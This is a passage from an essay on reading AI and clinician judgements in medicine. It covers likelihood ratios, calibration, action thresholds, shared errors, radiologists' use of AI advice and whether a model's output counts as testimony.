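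Birch would convert each p-value into an upper limit on the Bayes factor, which serves here as the likelihood ratio. The limit is 1 ÷ (−*e* × *p* × ln *p*), or about 2.5 for a p-value of 0.05 and 53 for 0.001. If the probability that the patient is responding starts at Birch's rough base rate of 10%, a p-value of 0.05 raises it to at most 21% and a p-value of 0.001 raises it to at most 86%, although the yes/no rule would give both families much the same news.

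A risk score needs different handling from a flag because it already includes a base rate, normally that of the data used to build or recalibrate the model. It therefore corresponds to the odds after the result. Suppose 10% of patients in the model's data have the disease, and the model gives a patient 50%. If the clinician multiplies the odds of 1 by the base-rate odds of 1/9, she counts the base rate twice and gets 10%, as though she had never seen the score. If the base rate at her hospital is also 10%, she should use the score as it is. If it is 1%, she should first divide the odds of 1 by 1/9 to recover the likelihood ratio of 9, then multiply by the new base-rate odds of 1/99, which gives about 8%. This correction works only if the disease produces the same inputs in both places and differs only in how common it is.

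The confidence a language model states in words or numbers is harder to interpret. It usually refers to the model's answer, so "90% confident" could mean a 90% probability of either disease or no disease, depending on the answer. The model also generates this confidence as text, and it may not match how often such answers are right. Until someone has checked it against known outcomes, a user can't infer a probability or a likelihood ratio from it. Confidence scores for protein structures and risk scores in court need the same kind of check.

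### How well the numbers match the outcomes

Hospitals often use clinical models without knowing whether the models' probabilities are accurate. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found that developers had assessed calibration for only a third of the models in use. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, found that only 9 of 45 studies reported an explicit calibration analysis.

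A model that is well calibrated in one place may not be in another. *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients* reports on a model for patients with diabetes and heart disease. Its probabilities fitted well on internal validation data, but in external validation its calibration intercept was −0.484, so a predicted 50% corresponded to an actual frequency of about 38%. Calibration may also worsen with time. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* found that it commonly did over 12 to 36 months, although few studies followed a model for longer than a year.

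A hospital can recalibrate a model by adjusting its probabilities to fit recent outcomes. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue that the hospital should first find out why the probabilities no longer fit. If the disease has become rarer, scaling down the odds may be enough. But if a laboratory has changed how it measures an input, the scores may be wrong by different amounts for different patients, and the hospital would do better to correct the input.

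Language models tend to be overconfident about medical questions. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026), a preliminary study, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on four medical benchmarks. The model's average stated probability exceeded its accuracy by 8 to 16 percentage points. On one set of 1,373 examination questions, it gave 93% of its answers a probability of at least 90%, and 86% of those answers were right. When it gave a probability between 80% and 90%, it was right only 41% of the time, though there were fewer than 100 such answers.

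The results might be better in a clinic, because the examination questions were unusual. A fifth had no correct medical answer. For 162 questions, the right response was "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose it for only 8.6% of those, and its mistakes on them account for well over half of its errors. On 915 difficult diagnostic cases from medical journals, answers with a stated probability of at least 90% were right 91% of the time. So the same stated confidence can be roughly accurate on one task and too high on another, and the model does not reliably identify questions that have no answer.

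The study also tested Jev, a model that produces probabilities directly for a fixed list of options. Jev was better calibrated on the examination questions. But when Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho kept only each model's most confident answers, about half, GPT-6 Sol was at least as accurate as Jev. GPT-6 Sol's confidence was too high, but it was still useful for deciding which answers to check first.

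### The threshold for acting

The strength of the evidence is a separate question from how much evidence a clinician needs before acting. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) recounts the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 argument that how sure people need to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. The mistake can be accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, and the risk of either is called inductive risk. People should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

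Kaivanto and Steel use signal detection theory to work out where the threshold should be. Their condition amounts to a minimum likelihood ratio:

minimum ratio = odds that the patient is healthy × (harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a miss)

The harm of each mistake is how much worse it is than getting the same patient right. The model's flag has a ratio of 9 in each of the following three cases. At a base rate of 10%, the odds that a patient is healthy are 9. If a false alarm does one-ninth as much harm as a miss, the minimum ratio is 1, so any result that favours disease justifies treatment. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the minimum is 9, which the flag only just meets. At a base rate of 1%, with false alarms again one-ninth as harmful, the minimum is 11 and the flag falls short. A calibrated risk score already accounts for the base rate, so the clinician can compare it directly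 with a threshold based on the harms, as surgeons do with ADNEX. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, that threshold is 50%.

Differences in base rates can change the threshold greatly. Kaivanto and Steel take a 1971 estimate that a false alarm for tuberculosis does 1/400 as much harm as a miss, and assume it holds everywhere. The minimum ratio is then 5 in the United States, 2.1 in Romania and 0.28 in Lusaka province in Zambia, where tuberculosis was far more common. A finding with a ratio of 3 would be enough to treat a patient as positive in Romania but not in the United States. In Lusaka, even a finding that counted mildly against tuberculosis would be enough. The 1971 estimate is open to question, because it came from asking about physicians' attitudes, including how much they valued their fees and their reputation with referring colleagues.

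Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, and should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. This is a good reason to prefer a risk score to a flag, which has somebody else's view of the harms built into it. But value judgements can enter before anyone calculates a probability. Heather Douglas points out that researchers make them when they decide whether to call a borderline sample malignant, and a model may learn from that label. The possible harm also affects how thoroughly people should test a model. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that inductive risk raises the standard for validating an opaque model externally.

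Birch's proposal for brain-injured patients shows how hard it is to keep values out of the evidence. Clinicians would talk with the family and then enter a prior probability that the patient is responding, which software would combine with the result from the brain recording. Birch wants them to start from the highest realistic base rate, because missing a responsive patient seems worse than wrongly believing that a patient responds. He also warns against "dogmatic" priors, such as 0.1%, which even very strong evidence could not raise above 50%.

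Wandrey, in *Patient values and inductive risk in disorders of consciousness*, replies that the patient's values should guide how people respond to the evidence, but should not set the prior. In about a third of cases, relatives wrongly predict what treatment a patient would want, and they may feel more guilt if their answers have also changed the diagnosis. Wandrey is right to separate the prior from the response, but still recommends the highest realistic base rate and admits that this choice is a value judgement. A family that hears a probability already raised out of caution will count the same worry twice if it then adds its own caution when deciding about treatment.

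## What makes a second judgement independent

People can also easily count the same evidence twice. The clinician's flag has a likelihood ratio of 8 (80% ÷ 10%) and the model's has one of 9. If both flag a patient, she could multiply the base-rate odds of 1/9 by 8 and then by 9, which gives odds of 8 to 1, or an 89% probability of disease. This calculation is right only if the two judgements are independent, and people use that word in several ways.

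People who call two judgements independent may mean that neither judge saw the other's verdict, as when the radiologists and the software in ScreenTrustCAD read each mammogram separately. They may mean that the judges used different evidence, such as a scan and a blood test. Or they may mean that the judges' errors are unrelated, so that once we know whether the patient has the disease, knowing one verdict doesn't help predict the other. Only this last condition, called conditional independence, justifies multiplying the likelihood ratios.

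Two good readers will agree on most patients because both respond to the disease, so their independence depends on how often they make the same mistakes. The table shows two possible patterns of agreement between their verdicts on the 1,000 patients. In both patterns, the clinician and the model have the same sensitivity and specificity as before.

| Who flags the patient | Unrelated errors: diseased / healthy | Probability of disease | Shared errors: diseased / healthy | Probability of disease |
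|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 / 9 | 89% | 76 / 45 | 63% |
| Model only | 18 / 81 | 18% | 14 / 45 | 24% |
| Clinician only | 8 / 81 | 9% | 4 / 45 | 8% |
| Neither | 2 / 729 | 0.3% | 6 / 765 | 0.8% |

The clinician wrongly flags 90 healthy patients. If the errors are unrelated, the model also flags 9 of them, the same 10% as among healthy patients generally. If the errors are shared, it flags 45. With shared errors, the joint likelihood ratio when both flag a patient is about 15 instead of 72, and the probability of disease is 63%. The number of diseased patients whom both miss also rises from 2 to 6 out of 100. When only the model flags a patient, shared errors make disease slightly more likely, because the clinician avoids fewer of the model's false alarms.

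Shared errors matter more when the disease is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI system that each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two flags raise it to 83.1% if the errors are unrelated. But if the AI repeats one in ten of the doctor's false alarms, instead of one in a hundred, two flags raise it to only about 33%.

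Using the same evidence is a common cause of shared errors, as when a clinician and a model both mistake a rib for a tumour on the same scan. But two readers of the same scan can make unrelated mistakes, for instance through occasional lapses of attention. Judges with different evidence can also fail on the same patients, because a very small tumour may neither show on a scan nor affect a blood test. Judging separately does not guarantee unrelated errors either. If radiologists labelled the model's training data, the model may have learned mistakes that the clinician also makes.

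### What radiologists did with a second judgement

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far radiologists' judgements overlapped with an AI system's, and how radiologists interpreted the AI's predictions. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 academic algorithm called CheXpert, used only the image.

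Of the radiologists, 159 never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read 60 patients under all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before seeing the same patient again. The other 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged everyone against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had the X-ray and the history. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and surrounding area.

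The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's unaided reading reached 0.88, so using both could help. Yet seeing the AI's probabilities did not bring radiologists closer to the specialists' opinion on average, even though it shrank the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average distance from the specialists' opinion by 4%.

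The average includes both gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when it gave a middling probability. They also improved when they had been unsure themselves, and got worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not, on average, do worse with more of it, so the losses suggest that radiologists made mistakes in combining the AI's prediction with their own reading.

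To find the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues used the two groups that had read the same patients with and without the AI. They fitted a more flexible version of Bayes' rule:

odds with the AI = (AI's likelihood ratio)^*b* × (odds without the AI)^*d*

A person who gave each source its proper weight would have exponents of 1 for both. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. With an exponent of 0.26, a radiologist would treat a likelihood ratio of 9 as if it were about 1.8. The researchers call this underweighting of the AI automation neglect.

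The other mistake is using the wrong likelihood ratio in the equation. The correct ratio measures what the AI's prediction adds to what the radiologist has already seen. The version of the equation that fitted best used the ratio for the prediction alone, as though the radiologist's reading and the AI's were conditionally independent. This is correlation neglect, which the researchers define a little more broadly and call signal dependence neglect.

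Correlation neglect can make a person update in the wrong direction as well as too far. Suppose the base rate of a disease is 10%, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 50%, and the AI gives 30%. On its own, the AI's 30% is evidence for disease because it is above the base rate, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. If she treats it as new evidence and gives it full weight, her estimate rises to 79%. But the AI may be responding to the same shadow. If it usually gives a much higher probability when such a shadow really is disease, 30% is evidence against disease and her estimate should fall.

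The researchers estimated that in 22.5% of assessments, the AI's prediction pointed one way if the radiologist's own reading was taken into account and the opposite way if it wasn't. In those cases, seeing the prediction moved radiologists about 4 percentage points further from the specialists' opinion. In another 25%, where correlation neglect would only make radiologists update too little, seeing it moved them nearly 10 points closer. In the rest, where they might update in the right direction but too far, it moved them 3 points further away. These effects almost cancel out, which is how an accurate AI could make no difference on average.

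One weakness of the experiment is that it used the specialists' opinion as the right answer, and that opinion could be wrong. If radiologists in general misread a certain kind of shadow, the five specialists probably do too, and their misreading would count as correct. The results held under several other definitions of the right answer, but all of these also relied on radiologists. The researchers preregistered the experiment, but not their procedure for estimating the two mistakes.

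Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that people generally mistake agreement for independent evidence. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's recommendation, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. When their initial estimate was above about 62%, an "over 21" recommendation barely changed it on average. If they had treated the AI's agreement as independent evidence, they should have become more confident.

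Kovach and colleagues found that two other rules predicted these revisions better than the kind of equation fitted to the radiologists. Under one rule, people keep their view if the recommendation already fits it, and otherwise move part of the way towards the recommendation. The radiologists were experts who saw probabilities, whereas these participants were members of the public who saw one of two possible verdicts. Correlation neglect may be more likely when the AI supplies a number, but neither experiment tested that.

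Given how the radiologists in their study behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. For airspace opacity, a radiologist would be involved in 51% of cases if missing the condition were serious enough, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. Many more cases would go to radiologists with the AI if they correctly combined its predictions with their own judgement. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

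### When more overlap makes advice harmful

Amin and colleagues developed a mathematical model of the same problem. They split the effect of showing someone an AI's output into two parts:

benefit of AI advice = marginal value − behavioural penalty

The marginal value is how much the advice would reduce the person's expected loss if she used it perfectly. The behavioural penalty is how much she loses by using it imperfectly. If the penalty is larger, she would do better without the advice. The equation holds for squared error and similar measures of loss, whatever mistakes she makes in using the advice.

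A very accurate AI can add little to the judgement of an expert who already has most of its information. Amin and colleagues represent information as a large number of small, equally useful cues about an unknown quantity. The person and the AI each have some of these cues. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, so if the AI uses 100 cues and the person has 67 of them, the overlap is 67%. Amin and colleagues assume that the cues' errors are unrelated, so judgements based on different cues must have unrelated errors in their model, though different evidence doesn't guarantee this in a clinic.

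The person in the model neglects correlation. She knows how accurate she and the AI are, but combines their estimates as if they shared no cues. Let *p* be the precision of what was known beforehand, *h* the precision of her information and *a* that of the AI's. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the errors, so higher is better.) With *T* = *p* + *h* + *a* and overlap *λ*, her expected squared error is

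1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*²

The first term is the error she would have if the sources really were independent, and the second is the cost of overlap. On her own her error would be 1/(*p* + *h*), and the AI's would be 1/(*p* + *a*). Setting *p* and *h* to 1 shows which option is best as the AI improves:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | *a* below 1.55 | *a* above 1.55 |
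| 67% | *a* below 0.68 | *a* from 0.68 to 1.10 | *a* above 1.10 |
| 85% | *a* below 1 | never | *a* above 1 |

When overlap is below one-half, even a weak AI helps, because most of its information is new to the person. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI does harm because she gains little and counts much of her own evidence twice. A stronger AI adds enough new information to outweigh this harm. When overlap is high (here, above 75%), showing her the AI's output is never the best option, and whichever of the two is more accurate alone should make the decision.

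The AI alone eventually does best in every row. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI systems keep improving and people do not get better at using them. This conclusion depends heavily on the second condition. With an overlap of 67% and an AI with *a* = 1.2, the person's expected squared error is 0.50 alone and 0.47 with the AI, while the AI's is about 0.45. But if she allowed for the overlap, her error with the AI would be about 0.44, the lowest of the four. In the model, a person who correctly combines her judgement with the AI's prediction always improves on the AI alone, as long as she has information that the AI lacks. Amin and colleagues also make this point, and suggest training people to notice overlap and building AI systems that predict what people miss.

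Even if people never improve, the AI may never become precise enough to decide alone. In the model, it can use cues such as test results but not some that are available only at the bedside, which limits its precision. At 45% overlap, the AI should decide alone only once its precision reaches 1.55. If the cues it can use add up to 1.4, it will never reach that level. Developers could raise the limit by giving it new kinds of data, but that could also change the overlap, which Amin and colleagues expect to stay stable only while the AI draws on the same pool of information.

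The person in the model also gives the AI full weight, unlike the radiologists. Suppose she counted only 26% of its precision and still neglected the overlap. A very weak AI would then harm her only if the overlap exceeded 87%, instead of 50%, because discounting the AI also discounts the evidence she counts twice. But she would make less use of a strong AI, so at 45% overlap the AI should replace her once its precision reached about 1.28, instead of 1.55. Underweighting the AI can therefore protect people from a weak system while strengthening the case for automating with a good one.

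A hospital could give the AI's prediction more weight than the clinician's judgement and still use what she knows. It could record her judgement and combine it with the prediction, using a formula that accounts for the information they share. The model gives good reason not to assume that keeping a person in charge improves decisions, but it doesn't show that the clinician's information will become worthless.

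### Does the expert know something the model does not?

Comparing her accuracy with an algorithm's won't show whether she has such information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on two things, only one of which is in the data. An algorithm measures that one precisely. An expert can observe both, but she registers only whether each is high or low, and her judgement is erratic. The algorithm can easily be more accurate than she is, even though her forecasts contain information that no algorithm could extract from the data.

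Their test looks for this extra information by comparing nearly identical cases. Suppose two emergency patients have the same recorded data. A physician admits one and sends the other home, and it turns out that only the one she admitted needed hospital care. If physicians respond to nothing useful beyond the recorded data, they were as likely to have made these two decisions the other way round. One pair could easily be luck, so the test uses many:

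1. Pair up the patients whose recorded data are most alike.
2. In each pair, swap the physicians' decisions with a probability of one-half, and count the errors that result.
3. Repeat this many times, say 1,000.
4. Work out how often the shuffled decisions did at least as well as the real ones.

If that happened in only 10 of the 1,000 rounds, the *p*-value would be about 0.01, which is good evidence that the physicians were using information that wasn't in the data. The pairs have to be close matches, because otherwise physicians may seem to have private information when they are only responding to recorded differences between the two patients.

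Alur and colleagues applied the test to patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel at the emergency department of a large hospital system. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the physicians at identifying who needed to be hospitalised. Yet the test gave strong evidence that the physicians' decisions contained information that the score lacked. A hospital that compared only accuracy might have replaced the physicians with the score and lost that information.

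A positive result shows that combining the two sources could help, but not that physicians will improve when they see the score. A negative result may only mean that there were too few patients or close matches. The test is also poor at detecting rare exceptions, such as broken-leg cases, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the model leaves out. A doctor may be right to override the model in one such case a year, which is too few for the test to detect.

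Passing the test also does not justify multiplying likelihood ratios. Suppose the test uses the model's output as the only recorded data and checks whether the clinician separates diseased from healthy patients among those the model flags. If her errors are unrelated to the model's, she flags 72 of the 90 diseased patients and 9 of the 90 healthy ones. If they share errors, she flags 76 of the diseased patients and 45 of the healthy ones. She adds information in both cases, and the test would detect it with enough patients, but her flag raises the probability of disease from 50% to 89% in the first case and only to 63% in the second. To find out which case applies, a hospital has to compare the clinician's errors with the model's on patients whose diagnosis it knows.

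The radiology experiment made both comparisons. Among patients to whom the AI gave similar probabilities, radiologists working without it gave higher probabilities to those the specialists judged to have the condition, so the radiologists had information that the AI's prediction didn't capture. But both among patients with the condition and among those without it, radiologists gave higher probabilities where the AI did. Their judgements were therefore not conditionally independent of the AI's predictions, even though they hadn't seen them.

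### Why judge first?

A clinician who reads a scan before seeing the model's output prevents the output from influencing her reading, but the order does nothing else to make her judgement independent. Her reading and the model's output are still based on the same image, so the same shadow may cause an error in both.

Preventing that influence is still worthwhile. If she looks at the model's verdict first and copies it, her flag adds no information, and the probability of disease stays at 50%. She may also follow the model when her own reading would have been right, an error called automation bias. A break between readings may also prevent the influence. The radiologists who saw each patient four times leaned towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

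Judging first also gives the hospital a record of what she thought without the model, which it needs to measure shared errors. But she may still combine the two judgements badly. The data that showed automation neglect and correlation neglect included the 35 radiologists who read every patient without the AI before seeing its predictions.

Once she has revised her view, her colleagues need to know that it already takes the model's output into account. Suppose her errors and the model's are unrelated, both flag the patient, and she correctly puts the probability at 89%. If a colleague mistakes this for her unaided opinion and counts the model's flag again, the colleague's estimate will be almost 99%. The patient's notes should therefore give her first reading, the model's output and her final estimate separately.

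## Whether a model's output is testimony, an instrument reading or neither

If a colleague looks at a scan and tells a clinician that the tumour is malignant, he is giving her testimony. Philosophers use the word for anything one person tells others, in speech or in writing. On most accounts a thermometer reading isn't testimony, although people learn from it too. When a model outputs "malignant, 87%", it isn't obvious whether the clinician is more like someone listening to a colleague or someone reading a thermometer. The answer affects whether she may accept the output without checking it, who is responsible if it is wrong, and what should make her doubt it.

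The percentage complicates the comparison, because she could accept the probability on trust but not the diagnosis. If she believed "malignant" every time a well-calibrated model gave 87%, she would be wrong for 13% of those patients.

### Why people may believe what others tell them

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the view at least as far back as David Hume, and adds that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable. This is hard to get, because checking what one person says often means asking another. It may also be the wrong thing to look for, since people are much more reliable about their own taste in music than about politics. Local reductionists want evidence only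 that the particular speaker is reliable on that kind of subject and occasion.

Local reductionism suits the model well. The clinician would want to know what share of tumours that scored about 87% turned out to be malignant, preferably at her own hospital and on the same scanner. But she probably didn't run the validation study, so most of her evidence that the model is reliable is testimony. If testimony can't count as evidence here, she isn't justified in relying on the model, or on almost anything else in medicine. Critics of local reductionism similarly object that young children seem justified in believing their parents long before they could have checked their parents' record.

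Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless she has a defeater, which here means a reason to think that what he says is false or unlikely to be true. Thomas Reid compared testimony with perception, and argued that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear and to sense when they shouldn't believe it. Opponents think this view permits gullibility. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines someone finding a notebook dropped by aliens, which seems to report in English that tigers ate some of their friends. She argues that the reader has no particular reason to doubt the report, but that believing it would still be irrational.

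The model is closer to the notebook than to a stranger giving directions. Nothing in human nature makes a neural network accurate, and the clinician's sense of when a person is bluffing doesn't help her judge a percentage. "Malignant, 87%" looks the same whether it comes from a validated model or one trained on mislabelled scans. Some philosophers defend a hybrid view, on which a hearer needs weaker reasons to trust a speaker who is in fact reliable. That would let the clinician rely on a reliable model just because her hospital had approved it.

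On the assurance view, a speaker who testifies offers a guarantee rather than evidence. Goldberg quotes Richard Moran's idea that the speaker gives this "guarantee" of truth by presenting his words as an assertion. The colleague who calls the tumour malignant takes responsibility for being right, and the clinician can hold him to it. Nobody takes that responsibility for a model's output of "malignant, 87%". The developer might guarantee that about 87% of tumours with this score are malignant, but no one at the company has considered this patient. The output therefore gives the clinician evidence, but no one has guaranteed that this patient's tumour is malignant.

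### Belief, intention and accountability

The simplest argument against machine testimony is that machines have no beliefs or intentions. Lackey holds that only persons testify, because only they have intentions, desires and goals. But she also argues that a speaker can testify without believing what she says, as when a creationist teacher gives an accurate lesson on evolution. Freiman and Miller (2020) report in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* that the philosopher Billy Wheeler asks why a machine's lack of belief should then disqualify it. Wheeler also points out that, on Lackey's account, an eavesdropper can learn from testimony the speaker did not intend her to hear.

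Accountability is a better basis for excluding machines. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, build on Robert Brandom's theory of assertion:

1. To assert something is to commit oneself to defending it with reasons and to accepting what follows from it.
2. Only someone who can be held responsible can make such a commitment.
3. Machines can't be held responsible.
4. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs aren't testimony.

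Brandom describes a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, without knowing that this is a reason to leave. The child doesn't really mean it. He also describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, but the parrot hasn't committed itself to the claim that the thing is coloured, or that it isn't green. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks.

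They acknowledge that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can sometimes report that red things are coloured, but object that it can't stop at a red light. This objection is weak, since a driverless car can stop at one. Their main argument doesn't depend on it, because a car that fails to stop still can't answer for the failure.

Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's "assertions" give people no reason for belief or action unless a person vouches for them. Taken literally, this goes too far. They accept that the parrot's squawk is evidence of something red. Similarly, a flag that is nine times as probable in diseased patients as in healthy ones is evidence of disease, whether or not anyone vouches for it. But the clinician can't learn that ratio from the flag itself. She knows it only because people measured it and stand by their measurements, so her justification for believing the model depends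 on those people.

### Something close to testimony

Ernest Sosa, by contrast, treats testimony as a kind of instrument. People depend on satnavs and watches without knowing how they work, and he thinks they depend on speakers in much the same way, because both regularly indicate the truth. Freiman and Miller object that people say many false things, so testimony in general isn't reliable enough. This objection doesn't rule out Sosa's comparison for a particular source with a good record. Freiman and Miller also object that instruments aren't reliable by themselves. Even standard time is a weighted average of several atomic clocks, which tick at slightly different rates and which people recalibrate when they drift too far apart.

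Sanford Goldberg used to distinguish sharply between testimony and instrument readings. He argued that a belief based on a thermometer is only as good as the user's own grounds for relying on it, whereas a belief based on testimony also depends on how well the speaker formed her own belief. He later accepted that the norms instrument makers follow give users legitimate expectations. But a thermometer's makers vouch for it in general, not for a particular reading, such as the 38.2°C a father gets when he takes his daughter's temperature.

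Freiman and Miller reply that human speakers don't always vouch for the content either. In their example, a constable wonders how his wife is, and his question reaches her through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour. The answer, "She's fine", comes back the same way, and each messenger is responsible only for passing it on correctly. The example doesn't help with predictions, however, because the wife knows how she is, whereas nobody at the start of the model's chain knows whether the tumour is malignant. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated airport announcements "fake testimony" but allows that listeners can rely on them, because they relay what is known. That reason doesn't cover predictions either, since a prediction goes beyond what anyone knows.

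Philip Nickel argues that a machine produces insincere speech if its function is to report the truth and its designer deliberately programs it to do otherwise. Freiman and Miller give the examples of a call centre that tells callers by recording that they are third in line when they may not be, and of speedometers that overstate a car's speed for safety and liability reasons. A company that worried about lawsuits over missed cancers could similarly inflate its model's probabilities. Nickel counts an output as testimony only if it could in principle be insincere. Freiman and Miller find this too strict, because it excludes a simple automated gate announcement that would be an assertion if an employee made it.

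Quasi-testimony is a proposed term for a machine's linguistic output that its makers designed to resemble human testimony closely enough and that meets norms like those for testimony. "Malignant, 87%" probably qualifies. If the same network drew a red patch over the tumour instead, it would be just as accurate, but the output wouldn't qualify because images aren't linguistic. The term is therefore useful for describing how people receive an output, but it doesn't indicate how much weight the output deserves.

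Freiman and Miller kept the prefix "quasi" because machines differed from people in four ways. Machines weren't playful, they kept to scripted contexts, they made different mistakes (one charged a driver 81 billion dollars for a tank of petrol), and they had no moral worth. Freiman and Miller expected these differences to last as long as machines ran on digital code. The first two have largely gone, because language models, which still run on digital code, can make jokes and move between subjects that nobody scripted. The different mistakes and the lack of moral worth matter more for reliance.

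*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) updates the proposal for systems such as ChatGPT. An output is AI-testimony if it states or implies a proposition, an AI generated it without direct human involvement, and people experience it much as they would a human telling them the same thing. This excludes recorded announcements and messages that a phone reads aloud. Freiman adds that the person gains knowledge if the proposition is true. As written, this is too generous. None of the conditions requires the AI to be reliable, so a chatbot that guessed the right diagnosis would count as giving its user knowledge.

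Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends a "technological testimony" that doesn't take humans as the standard. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) treats testimony as a way of modelling AI systems, which can act much like experts and advisers in some situations. Philosophers could then apply what they know about choosing between human experts to choosing between AI systems, without first settling whether the systems really testify. A speaker in a UC Irvine conference booklet (2026) compares generative AI with an external instrument, an artificial agent, an extension of its user and a group, and suggests that different models may suit different technologies.

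### Duede's case for a new category

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that deep learning models are neither instruments nor experts. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on them and asks whether past success provides the justification. The overall record of deep learning can't justify it, because nobody counts the failed attempts. A particular model's score on unseen test data is more relevant but still insufficient, because models with equal scores can behave very differently in use. Cases that are rare in the test data may also be more common in the world. Scientists can't discard the bad models by examining what each has learned, because the models are opaque.

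People can have other reasons to trust an instrument. In a Geiger counter, radiation frees electrons in a gas, those electrons free more, and the device detects the resulting charge. If the voltage is high enough, this happens by physical necessity. People can rely on such a process without understanding it, as seventeenth-century astronomers did when they used telescopes without knowing how the lenses magnified. A trained network runs on a physical computer, but it is a mathematical function, and no physical process makes a malignant tumour produce the output "malignant" in the way that heat makes the mercury in a thermometer expand.

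Other instruments, such as computer simulations, work by carrying out a procedure. Someone who simulates a double pendulum may be unable to check every step, but she knows the numerical methods and when they apply. A network also carries out a procedure, and an engineer can write down all its arithmetic, but nobody can state the general principle behind that arithmetic or the conditions under which it fails. Tools that highlight the influential parts of an image show only how the network responds near one input, so they don't reveal a general rule.

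The remaining option is to trust a model as we trust an expert. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and reviewers accepted the proof. She is relying on their reputations, but this is acceptable only because someone has examined the proof. Duede grants for the sake of argument that a network has reasons for its outputs, but nobody can evaluate those reasons, so relying on the network can't be justified in the same way. He concludes that reliance on these models needs a category of its own, and sees promise in techniques for studying a model through observation and experiment, as scientists study any other object.

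The argument against relying on past success is the weakest part. It shows that one test set isn't enough, but a hospital can also test a model on other scanners, at other sites and over several years. Much of medicine already depends on this kind of evidence. A blood test for cancer measures a protein by a physical process, but the link between the protein and the disease is statistical, and doctors learn its strength from studies of patients. An image model needs broader testing of the same kind because it can go wrong in many more ways than a test for one protein.

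The comparison with experts also depends on the example. A mathematician can write out a proof, but a radiologist has no equivalent, and her colleagues judge her partly by how often she is right. The new category also has little in it so far. Duede admits that the techniques for studying models often fail to provide the justification people need. If they do fail and past success doesn't count, it is unclear what justifies the reliance Duede accepts. The most plausible answer is success over a wide range of conditions, together with experiments on the model and expert knowledge of the field, which is roughly what computational reliabilism proposes.

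Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* discusses accounts of science on which researchers depend on trust in people who can take responsibility for their choices. An opaque AI system can't take on that role, and it doesn't fit the usual role of an instrument either. This is a serious difficulty for those accounts, but it isn't a reason against relying on the system, because the system's reliability depends on the people who build and test it, not on its own sense of responsibility.

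### Language models that give reasons and give way

Duede's paper appeared in November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Unlike an image classifier, a language model can produce reasons for its answer and respond to questions about them, which makes it look much more like an expert. But it generates the reasons as text, just as it generates the answer, and they may not describe what led to the answer.

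A model's reasons can still be useful if the user can check them without relying on the model. If a language model produces a proof, a mathematician can evaluate it as she would a student's. If a model points to a shadow in the left lung, the clinician can look there. In these cases the reason supports the conclusion regardless of where it came from. A reason that the user can't or doesn't check adds much less, and can make things worse. The 46 physicians in the experiment described earlier resisted wrong advice far less often when it came with a citation.

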